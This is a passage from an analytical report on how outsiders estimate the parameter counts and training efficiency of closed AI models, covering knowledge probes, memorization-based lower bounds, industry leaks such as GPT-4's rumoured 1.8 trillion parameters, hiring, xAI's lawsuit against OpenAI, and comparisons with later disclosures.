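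GPT-5.5 could have done well in this tier because it is very large, or because OpenAI trained it on more text about obscure subjects or repeated that text more often. Li's results show that the training text matters a lot. Models were much more accurate about the founding years of journals than those of towns, after allowing for prominence. They were also much more accurate about computer scientists whose names were attached to widely used software than about others with similar citation counts.

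Another check is to compare the size estimates from a model's answers with and without extra reasoning, because reasoning does not change the number of parameters. Li's original scoring gave estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 of 2.4 trillion parameters without reasoning and 5.3 trillion with it. For xAI's Grok 4.20, the estimates were 110 billion and 540 billion. The corrections reduced the ratio between the two estimates to 1.2 for Opus, but only to 3.9 for Grok.

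### What held up

Three of the paper's claims survived the replication, and two of them matter for estimating size. The first is that total parameters predict the recall of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters do, which makes sense because a fact can be stored in any expert. In Li's original data, total parameters explained 79 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters 51 percent. The advantage is smaller than those percentages suggest, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to see. In the test that left out one model at a time, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active parameters.

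More importantly, Li found that recall at a given size has not improved over time. He added release date to the regression, using 96 open-weight models from September 2023 to April 2026. At a fixed size, scores changed by −0.1 percentage points a month (95 percent interval −0.31 to +0.08). He compared this with the "densing law", a published claim that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to obscure facts, scores should have risen by 1.17 points a month. The two researchers who reran the analysis tried separate baselines for each developer, removed the reference models, and scored with and without the floor. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

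On GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test of graduate-level science questions, scores at a fixed model size rose by about 2 points a month. Size explained only 52 percent of the variation in those scores, compared with 90 percent for the same models' scores on Li's questions. Analysts can therefore use old open-weight models to help estimate a new closed model's size from its recall of obscure facts, but not from its answers to science questions. Knowledge probes also largely avoid the circularity of estimating compute from benchmark scores, as long as a developer's secret methods improve reasoning without affecting recall of obscure facts.

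The same questions can help show whether a developer trained a new model separately or built on an old one. This matters for estimating efficiency because a model built on an old one also benefits from the compute spent on the old one. Models trained separately almost never invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 56 percent of the time, which suggests that they share the same weights. Between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the figure was below 10 percent. Li infers that these were probably separate training runs, though he cannot exclude heavy changes to an existing model. Some of the comparisons rest on only about a dozen shared errors.

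### Lower bounds from famous books

Nikolić's *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (May 2026) takes a more cautious approach. Nikolić assumed that every general-purpose model has seen texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution many times, so differences in training data should matter less. The test gives a model between 4 and 24 consecutive words from one of 37 such texts and asks for the next word. It needs no factual questions and no second model to grade the answers.

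Each model took the test at six lengths, with 100 passages per text and five versions of the instructions. Nikolić also used four obscure texts to measure how well each model predicts words it has probably not memorized. This produced 444 accuracy figures per model, counted both with and without subtracting the obscure-text baseline. A statistical technique called principal component analysis combined these figures into a single number, z, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. For 19 dense open-weight models, size in billions of parameters followed the curve

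N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out one model at a time, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. Half the estimate therefore serves as a lower bound. A separate test compares the model with each dense model directly, and the largest one that it beats consistently across the texts gives another bound. The final result is the higher of the two.

On 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, the lower bound ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size, so Nikolić gives no single best estimate for closed models. The bound is also uncertain because it assumes that a mixture-of-experts model cannot recall more than a dense model with the same total size. For WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion parameters, the curve gave 302 billion, and the bound held only because Nikolić had halved that estimate.

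The table compares the bounds for some closed models with the estimates from Li's original scoring.

| Model | Lower bound from famous texts | Original estimate from obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 5.3 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 720 billion |
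| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35 billion | 158 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 65 billion |

The two columns are consistent, since a model can be much larger than its lower bound. If the closed models behave like the 16 open-weight ones, GPT-5.4 could have from about 130 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and Opus 4.6 from 500 billion to 3.9 trillion. The methods disagree, however, about whether Anthropic's small Haiku model grew or shrank between versions. Nikolić attributes this to how Li's scoring treats refusals, which is plausible because the newer Haiku refuses more often.

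Nikolić also notes that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have the same bound, 111 billion parameters, and suggests that OpenAI improved its models without making them larger. The evidence for this is weak. Command A, one of the dense models used for comparison, has 111 billion parameters, and the shared bound means that both GPT models beat it but did not clearly beat a larger one. Four open-weight models with 397 billion to 1 trillion parameters also got the same bound.

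### From size to efficiency

Knowing a model's total size exactly would still leave its developer's training efficiency uncertain, because training compute depends on active parameters and training tokens. Suppose a probe correctly showed that the invented model from the first section has 1 trillion total parameters. Open-weight models differ widely in the share of their parameters they use for each token. One version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 has 300 billion total parameters and 47 billion active ones, a ratio of about 6, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 80 billion and 3 billion, a ratio of about 27. If both ratios were possible, the invented model could have between 37 and 157 billion active parameters. Using the correct figure of 20 trillion training tokens, an analyst would then estimate an efficiency gain between 3 and 13, while the true gain is 5.

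GPT-5.5's total size is also uncertain. Applying the same two ratios to totals of 1.5 to 9.7 trillion parameters gives 56 billion to 1.5 trillion active parameters. That is a 27-fold range, and the analyst still has to make an assumption about training tokens. Estimates from serving costs could narrow the range because they depend more on active parameters, but they also have large errors.

Size can still help explain why a new model is better. If a new model has about as many parameters as an older one but reasons better, its developer must have used better methods or data, or trained it on more text. Only better methods or data would count as an efficiency gain. If the new model is larger, size may account for some of the improvement. GPT-5.5 is estimated to be more than twice as large as GPT-5 under the original scoring, but nearly the same size under the corrected scoring. Analysts therefore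 cannot yet tell how much of the improvement came from size.

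## Leaks, insider remarks, hiring and lawsuits

Estimates of a model's active parameters based on its prices, speed and test answers can span a 27-fold range. Anyone who has seen the real figure could simply state it, and people in the industry do talk. The value of what they say depends mostly on how they could know it. A developer's own staff know the most but choose what to reveal. Partners and suppliers see parts of the work, while rivals hear gossip and hire one another's researchers. Analysts collect what these people tell them, usually without naming anyone. The person behind an anonymous online account may or may not have excellent access.

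Named employees have given outsiders some of their best facts, such as Greg Brockman's remark about 100,000 GPUs and Dario Amodei's about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither man gave a model's size. Some staff remarks reach the public secondhand and are harder to trust. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, a Chinese article from August 2026, relays an unsourced claim that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told colleagues the company had solved key problems in pre-training. If Chen did say this, outsiders learned where OpenAI's methods had improved but not how much compute the improvement saved.

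### GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters

The most widely repeated leak about a closed model is that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters. The number became widely known in June 2023 through Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a podcast episode with George Hotz, the hacker who founded the self-driving startup Comma.ai. Hotz said that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. He didn't say how he knew. The hosts asked listeners not to obsess over this part, "as it is mostly rumor".

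Soumith Chintala, who co-founded the library PyTorch at Meta, replied on Twitter that he "might have heard the same". He guessed that people pass such information around but don't want to say it out loud, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). A day before Hotz's claim, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing AI work, had also hinted at a mixture design, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge noted. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and used GPT-4 in Bing, so Parakhin was well placed to know, but he never explicitly confirmed the design.

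Three weeks later, SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account in a paid report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", whom they did not name, and that their firm had outlined the design in January, before GPT-4 came out. Someone soon posted the paid details on Twitter and Pastebin. According to these details, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them used at a time, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens at a cost of about $63 million.

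In March 2024, Nvidia, which supplied OpenAI's chips, used the same figure of 1.8 trillion parameters when it presented its new Blackwell chips with results for a model it called "GPT-MoE 1.8T". Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia who had been OpenAI's first intern, then posted that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 Blackwells, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4*.

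| Date | Speaker | Position | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2023 | Mikhail Parakhin | Partner (Microsoft) | Hint at a mixture design |
| 20 June 2023 | George Hotz | Founder of an unrelated startup | 8 parts of 220 billion |
| 20 June 2023 | Soumith Chintala | Rival (Meta) | "might have heard the same" |
| July 2023 | Patel and Wong | Analysts with unnamed sources | 16 experts of 111 billion; 1.8 trillion in total |
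| March 2024 | Jim Fan | Supplier (Nvidia) | "GPT-4-1.8T" |

OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied any of this. Nvidia's staff could have known the size from working with OpenAI. They could just as easily have picked a number that had been public for eight months, because it made a realistic test case.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said at the launch that a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 30 billion seconds "to train that model", according to ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC*. That comes to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If he meant GPT-4, the figure can be compared with the SemiAnalysis leak. The leak's two experts of 111 billion parameters each and 13 trillion tokens give 6 × (222 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²), or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and slightly more with the layers that every token passes through. The two figures are within a factor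 of two, but Huang's could derive from the leaked design.

Hotz's total parameter count for GPT-4 almost exactly matches the one from SemiAnalysis, though the designs differ. Two of SemiAnalysis's 111-billion-parameter experts have 222 billion parameters together, close to Hotz's 220 billion. Perhaps Hotz had heard that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and used about 220 billion of them for each token, and inferred that it had eight parts. This is a guess, but if it is right, Hotz's claim and the SemiAnalysis report are two versions of the same information.

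Some evidence that GPT-4 was a very large mixture-of-experts model doesn't depend on leaks. The March 2023 paper on cyber-defense had already estimated about 1.1 trillion parameters from OpenAI's own graph. Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100 chips could not read the weights of a dense trillion-parameter model fast enough to generate 33 tokens a second, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips. This supports a mixture design only if the model really is that large, and the argument is weaker for large batches, which use nearly all the experts. GPT-4 was probably a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters, but the figure of 1.8 trillion still depends on unnamed sources.

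Hotz said that secretive companies are usually "hiding something that's not that cool", and Patel and Wong of SemiAnalysis similarly thought OpenAI was hiding GPT-4's architecture because others could replicate it. Both explanations suggest that GPT-4 owed its lead more to spending and good engineering than to an unknown technique. That may be true of the architecture, but a leaked parameter count is poor evidence about the data or training procedure, which could also have produced a large efficiency gain.

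### False corroboration

By 2024, many sources gave the same figure for GPT-4's size. A page on LMU Munich's website, *Leaked Details on GPT-4*, repeated the claim of 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers and 16 experts. Epoch AI started from the same total when it estimated GPT-4o's size. Most of these figures go back to Hotz and SemiAnalysis, who may have had sources in common, so the agreement is less broad than it looks.

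The claim also sounded more certain as it was retold. Chintala wrote only that he might have heard the same thing. The Algorithmic Bridge wrote that he had "reaffirmed the leak", while warning that it was still a rumor. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023) said that Hotz's speculation "was later confirmed" by Chintala. Retelling could also change the number. The blogger Rickard multiplied 8 by 220 billion and got "about 1.2 trillion" instead of 1.76 trillion.

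Agreement reduces uncertainty only as far as the errors are independent. Suppose there are n estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, and r is the correlation between their errors on a logarithmic scale. The typical error of their average is then

2^√((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If five estimates are each off by a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, r is 0 and the error of their average falls to a factor of 1.4. If r is 0.5, the error is a factor of 1.7. If all five copy one number, r is 1, so the error stays at a factor of 2 and finding more copies doesn't reduce it.

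Very close agreement between estimates can be a warning sign. Methods that each have a threefold error should give scattered answers, so if several sources agree to within a few percent, they have probably copied from one another.

A number copied from a news article can be mistaken for inside knowledge. In October 2023, a Microsoft paper on CodeFusion, a code-generating model, listed GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion parameters. Many readers assumed that the researchers got the figure from OpenAI. The researchers then withdrew the paper, explaining that they took the number from a Forbes article without citing it and had no direct knowledge of the model's size.

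In December 2024, another paper with Microsoft authors, about finding errors in medical notes, listed GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion parameters, GPT-4o at about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 175 billion. The researchers described most of the sizes as estimates, but some readers again treated them as a leak. The GPT-4 figure is exactly 8 times 220 billion, and the GPT-4o figure is the one Erdil had published that month. The Claude figure is less than half of Erdil's, so the researchers evidently didn't take all their figures from him. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would not explain how they could know the size of an Anthropic model.

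### Elon Musk on Claude

In April 2026 Elon Musk said that Claude Sonnet has about 1 trillion parameters and Claude Opus about 5 trillion. His company xAI competes with Anthropic, so he could have heard these numbers from former Anthropic researchers, or his staff could have estimated them from Claude's speed and prices. He also had a reason to believe large figures, because xAI's smaller models look more efficient if Claude is large. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which has sold computing capacity to Anthropic, but a company that rents out chips doesn't necessarily know the size of the models running on them.

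Anthropic has not published the size of Opus or Sonnet. The corrected estimate from Li's knowledge probe is 1.4 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6. The original estimate was 5.3 trillion, which seemed to support Musk's figure of 5 trillion. Musk's figure for Sonnet lies between the original and corrected estimates for Sonnet 4.6. The probe is too imprecise to show that Musk was wrong, but it no longer offers much support for his Opus figure.

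### Dylan Patel on OpenAI and Anthropic

Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis and co-wrote its GPT-4 report, is probably the most influential analyst who uses unnamed sources. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said that OpenAI's models are "much more sparse" than Anthropic's, meaning that they use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. He said Anthropic's models are also sparse, but generally denser. He didn't say how he knew, and neither company has published the share its models use.

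If two closed models had the same total size and training text but differed in sparsity as much as the open-weight models ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-Next do, the denser one would take more than four times as much training compute as the other. An analyst who assumed the same sparsity for both would credit the denser model's developer with an efficiency gain it didn't have. Patel gave no figures, so an analyst can tell which way to adjust an estimate but not by how much.

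Patel also says the two companies' architectures are "quite different", which fits Epoch AI's measurements of how long the companies' models take to read prompts. But those measurements concern attention, not the share of parameters used for each token.

Patel also said that GPT-4o was slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. That would make GPT-4o more than three times as large as Erdil's estimate of 200 billion and close to the 720 billion from Li's original scoring. Patel's and Erdil's accounts are compatible if GPT-4o is much sparser than Erdil assumed.

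Patel clearly has informed sources. His firm, SemiAnalysis, has about 90 staff, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon contribute computing to its public tests of AI chips. He says that for several years he attended more than 40 conferences a year, where people told him about undisclosed suppliers and prices. But listeners can't tell whether a given remark comes from someone at the company, a supplier or his own calculations. His claims also aren't independent of the GPT-4 figure, which SemiAnalysis helped to establish.

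In another 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, Patel said that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At about 1,400 watts per chip, as at the Goodyear site, 200 megawatts would power about 143,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days. But Patel says that the newest chips do 3 to 5 times as much work per watt as the previous generation, which would raise the total to between 9 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if he is right about the power, the upper limit on compute depends heavily on the type of chip, and he doesn't say which one Anthropic used.

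### The rumor of a 10-trillion GPT-6

In August 2026 an X account called ChrisGPT reported that OpenAI would release GPT-6 Astra that month. The Wallstreetcn article, reposted from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan, combined this with an unconfirmed figure of 10 trillion parameters, which it said would make Astra more than five times as large as GPT-4. GPT-4's size is also unconfirmed.

Several people had made similar claims in July, describing a new pre-trained base model of about 10 trillion parameters that might handle 1.5 million tokens at once. Their figure could come from Li's original estimate of 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, which had spread widely that spring, though people might also have guessed a round number like 10 trillion independently.

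OpenAI has not published Astra's size, but outsiders can check other parts of the rumor. It was wrong about the release date, which was 3 September rather than in August, and about how many tokens Astra can handle, which is 1,050,000 rather than 1.5 million. It was apparently right that Astra has a new base, since OpenAI states in its data summary that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. However, someone with only a general knowledge of OpenAI's plans could have got this right without knowing the number of parameters.

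The article is also unreliable on OpenAI's earlier models. It claims that every model up to GPT-5.5 was built on GPT-4o, but Li's comparison of wrong answers suggests that OpenAI trained the versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 separately. It also gives the size of an earlier model, code-named Spud, as about 4 trillion "tokens", apparently confusing tokens with parameters.

The table gives the standing of each claim.

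| Claim | Speaker | Position | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters | Hotz, Patel and Wong, Fan | Outsider, analysts, supplier | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo has 20 billion | Microsoft researchers | Partner | Withdrawn; copied from a news article |
| GPT-4o has about 200 billion | Microsoft researchers | Partner | Presented as an estimate; unconfirmed |
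| Claude Sonnet has about 1 trillion and Opus 5 trillion | Elon Musk | Rival | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's | Dylan Patel | Analyst | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra has 10 trillion | Accounts on X | Unknown | Unconfirmed |

### What hiring can reveal

A company that hides its methods still has to recruit people to work on them. Its job advertisements list the skills it wants, and a sudden run of them in one field suggests that it is starting or expanding work there. Advertisements are weak evidence of differences between labs, because the leading labs all recruit in much the same fields. Outsiders can often learn more from who the company hires, since a new employee's earlier research is usually public.

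Noam Brown's move to OpenAI in July 2023 hinted at the company's research direction. At Meta, Brown had built systems that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy, and that improved their play by planning before they moved. On joining OpenAI, he announced that he would try to make such methods general. Outsiders could have correctly inferred that OpenAI was working on language models that reason before they answer. The company released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

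But nobody could have used the appointment to work out how large the gain would be. Brown speculated that success might one day produce language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4. Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning methods had cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. The two figures measure different things, and Epoch AI could make its estimate only after the models came out and outsiders could test them.

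Departures are harder to interpret. According to Wallstreetcn, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left on 5 August 2026 with three researchers to found a company, and Demis Hassabis stepped down as head of DeepMind the same day to become its chairman. The article's conclusion that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab was far too strong. People who leave take their knowledge and future ideas with them, but the code, data and trained models stay behind, and a lab's next releases depend largely on work it has already done.

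Researchers who change companies also limit how long a method stays secret. They can't legally take files to a new employer, but they will usually remember which approaches worked. If Chintala was right that people at rival labs were passing around details of GPT-4, competitors may know more about secret methods than the public does. An outsider who assumes that rivals know only what is in published papers could then overestimate a leading lab's advantage.

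### xAI's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit by xAI tested how much anyone can infer from recruitment. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI for OpenAI, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. xAI sued OpenAI in September, claiming that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded the entire source code of its Grok model to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to his own device.

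xAI's amended complaint listed the kinds of secret at stake. They included Grok's architecture, its training and fine-tuning processes, its way of splitting text into tokens, and the design of its computing clusters. xAI said that its method of allocating GPUs was more efficient than its competitors', but this concerned serving rather than training. A company has to describe a trade secret well enough to sue over it without giving it away, so outsiders learned which topics xAI considered valuable but not how its methods worked.

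OpenAI denied having acquired or used any of xAI's secrets. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), its lawyers wrote that Xuechen Li had never worked for the company and that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the files before he started there. They argued that the other recruits' access to secrets did not in itself amount to misuse.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI for now* (2026). xAI had instead pointed to eight employees who left at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In March the judge refused xAI a six-month pause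 to look for more evidence, saying it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

In its revised complaint, xAI said that OpenAI had asked Xuechen Li to present his work because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which Li understood well. xAI also claimed that OpenAI knew its next ChatGPT update "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning. OpenAI had said in its earlier motion that no such presentation took place.

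The judge dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026 (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). She found that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that this did not support an inference that OpenAI had pushed Xuechen Li to reveal anything confidential. She did not decide whether OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning. An analyst could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI wanted expertise in the field, but not that it was behind, since a company may also recruit because it is ahead and expanding or because the candidate is good.

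The case ended before either side had to hand over internal documents, so it produced no evidence about whether any method had moved between the companies. xAI had earlier obtained a court order that kept Xuechen Li from working at OpenAI, which then withdrew its job offer. This made it harder for xAI to argue that OpenAI had used anything he knew. xAI is suing Li separately, and federal agents have searched his home and seized his devices as part of a criminal investigation. Li denies wrongdoing.

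### Proving that a model contains a stolen method

Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had to work out from a finished model which methods its developer had used, much the same problem an analyst faces when estimating an efficiency gain. Beck Reed Riden compares the case with a 2019 dispute in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive of taking its code to a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced self-driving ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently so fast, and the court accepted this as evidence that the competitor had used WeRide's code. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where the code would have needed it.

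A similar argument would be hard to make about a language model. Leading labs often release much better models within months of each other, and outsiders can't tell whether a sudden improvement came from a stolen method, an independent discovery or more compute. A distinctive error or design choice would be better evidence, but the developer normally keeps the design secret.

### Other suits and company filings

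Other lawsuits have revealed even less about training. Apple has accused OpenAI of working with former Apple employees to misuse confidential information, but that case concerns consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*.

xAI is also fighting disclosure in court. It has challenged a California law that requires AI companies to describe what is in their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. California argues that the law serves an important public interest in transparency. If the state wins, analysts could learn more about the kinds of data companies use, although OpenAI's summary for the European Union shows how general such a description can be.

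Financial documents have been more useful, though they cover spending rather than methods. Epoch AI used investor documents to estimate OpenAI's research computing budget for 2024, which was far more than GPT-4.5 alone would have needed. Dylan Patel's account of a typical lab's budget helps explain the difference. He says about 50 percent of computing goes to research, 10 percent to developing the models the lab releases, and 40 percent to running models for users. By his figures, final training runs would take about a sixth of research and development computing, shared among every model the company trains that year.

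## How estimates compare with later disclosures

Outsiders have published many estimates of closed models, but developers seldom release the figures needed to check them. When two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but finding out which requires a figure from the developer or weights that anyone can download and count.

### The size of GPT-4o

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4o's size. Outsiders have estimated it from the model's price, speed and recall of obscure facts. Dylan Patel told Sequoia Capital that the model was "slightly smaller than DeepSeek V3".

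| Source | Method | Date | Total parameters | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Price and speed | December 2024 | 200 billion | 100–400 billion |
| Li, original scoring | Obscure facts | April 2026 | 720 billion | 240 billion–2.2 trillion |
| Li, revised scoring | Obscure facts | July 2026 | 390 billion | 120 billion–1.2 trillion |
| Patel | Not stated | 2026 | A little under 671 billion | None |

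Putting GPT-4o's new score of 65.4 percent into Li's revised formula, A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242, gives the revised estimate of 390 billion. The highest estimate is 3.6 times the lowest. All the stated ranges overlap between 240 and 400 billion, so Erdil and Li could both be right within their own margins. Patel's estimate of slightly less than 671 billion would then be wrong, because even 400 billion is far below that.

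A difference in sparsity could explain most of the gap. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, apparently with the same share of its parameters active. According to leaks, GPT-4 used 220 to 280 billion parameters for each token, so an eighth would be 28 to 35 billion. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If GPT-4o was as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, 28 to 35 billion active parameters would imply 500 to 630 billion in total, which fits Patel's description.

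GPT-4o's speed is some evidence against such a large total parameter count, though OpenAI could have spread the model over more chips. If the explanation is right, the disagreement hardly affects estimates of training compute, which depend on active parameters. But these comparisons are only between estimates, so they don't show how far any of them was from the true value.

### Grok 4.20

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said that its Grok 4.20 model has 0.5 trillion parameters. He is in a position to know, but xAI has not supported the figure with a technical report or released weights. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports xAI's statement that a new model, Grok V9-Medium, had finished training with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the production model. This implies that the production model has about 0.5 trillion, which gives Musk's figure some support, but both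 figures come from xAI.

Li did not use Grok to fit his line, so Musk's figure is a fair test of the knowledge probe. The table shows the four estimates, with their ratios to 500 billion in brackets.

| Scoring | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 110 billion (0.2) | 540 billion (1.1) |
| Revised | 689 billion (1.4) | 460 billion (0.9) |

Three of the four estimates are close to the disclosed figure. The original estimate without reasoning is too low by a factor of 4.5, and the revised results help explain why. Without reasoning, Grok 4.20 never declined to answer, and on the hardest tier it got 22 percent right and 78 percent wrong. With reasoning, it got 8 percent right and 11 percent wrong, and declined the rest. The original penalty for wrong answers therefore greatly lowered the score of the version without reasoning. When the penalty is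 removed, lucky guesses make that version look larger than the one that reasons.

Li's practice was to report whichever version scored higher, which gives estimates of 540 billion under the original scoring and 689 billion under the revised one. Both are within a factor of 1.4 of Musk's figure. This is the best result so far for a knowledge probe on a closed model, but it covers only one model, whose size is in a range where the fit includes many open-weight models. It is much weaker evidence for the estimates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which are larger than the size of any model in the fit.

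### Grok models with released weights

xAI has released the weights of some older models, so anyone can count their parameters. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, quotes the company's description of Grok-1 as a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, 25 percent of them active for each token. In August 2025 the company released Grok 2.5, its best model of the year before, as Jiang reported in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. A Hugging Face user, kimjohn, in *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, counted 269.5 billion parameters in the files, of which 115 billion are active, because the model uses two of its eight experts at a time.

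The best-known outside estimates from that period were for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so these releases can't confirm or refute any of them. But they show how an estimate could have gone wrong. From Grok-1 to Grok-2, total parameters fell by 14 percent while active parameters rose from about 79 billion to 115 billion. An analyst who accurately inferred total parameters by testing the models' knowledge would have seen a slightly smaller model and might have inferred that each training token took less compute, when it took almost 50 percent more.

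Grok-2 is also much denser than the open-weight models used earlier to set the sparsity range. It has 2.3 total parameters for each active one, while they have 6 to 27. An analyst who knew Grok-2's exact total and assumed a ratio in that range would have guessed 10 to 42 billion active parameters. Even with the right number of training tokens, the analyst would have underestimated training compute by a factor of 2.7 to 11, and therefore overestimated the efficiency of xAI's methods by the same factor.

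Grok 3 would be a more useful test, because Li's revised estimate for it is 2.1 trillion parameters. Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would release Grok 3's weights in about six months, and he confirmed the plan the following February, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). The test would be easy to pass, though, because the 90 percent range for Grok 3 runs from 0.64 to 6.6 trillion.

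### Tests on models of known size

Analysts can also test a method on open-weight models, whose sizes are public. Li's revised results include 32 entries for models known to have at least 200 billion parameters, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. The estimate is within a factor of 2 of the true size for 19 entries and within a factor of 10 for 29.

The three worst estimates were all too low. They put a fine-tuned version of Llama at 22 billion parameters instead of 405 billion, MiniMax M1 at 16 billion instead of 456 billion, and a modified DeepSeek V3.1 at 8 billion instead of 671 billion. When Li fitted his line and calculated its 3.2-fold error range, he left out models that refuse too often or that later training had damaged. That is reasonable for fitting a line, but it means the range applies only to closed models without the same problems. An analyst can count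 a closed model's refusals, but can't easily tell how much knowledge they hide.

The estimates can even put two models in the wrong order. Without extended reasoning, the estimates were 1.5 trillion parameters for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 181 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The actual counts are 284 billion for Flash and 1.6 trillion for Pro. Because both models come from one developer, it is risky to infer from similar estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic enlarged or shrank a model between versions.

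The probe's estimates are better for OpenAI's own open-weight models. It estimated 106 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b and 16 billion for gpt-oss-20b, so OpenAI's training data probably doesn't distort the estimates badly, at least for small models. However, both models were included in the data used to fit the probe.

Other methods have had fewer tests of this kind, and the scorecard below includes their results.

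One reason estimates based on a model's speed can fail is that they depend on how many bytes the analyst assumes each parameter takes up. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which is slightly more than half a byte each. An analyst who had correctly worked out from Kimi K3's speed how much data the chips read, but assumed one byte per parameter, would have estimated little more than half the true number of parameters.

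### Forecasts about the next generation

In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025. Scoring the forecast against his figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion parameters, means relying on a leak. The alternative is to apply the knowledge probe to GPT-4 as well. The revised score gives about 620 billion parameters, roughly a third of the leaked figure.

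| Model | Revised estimate (trillions) | Divided by leaked size of GPT-4 | Divided by probe's estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
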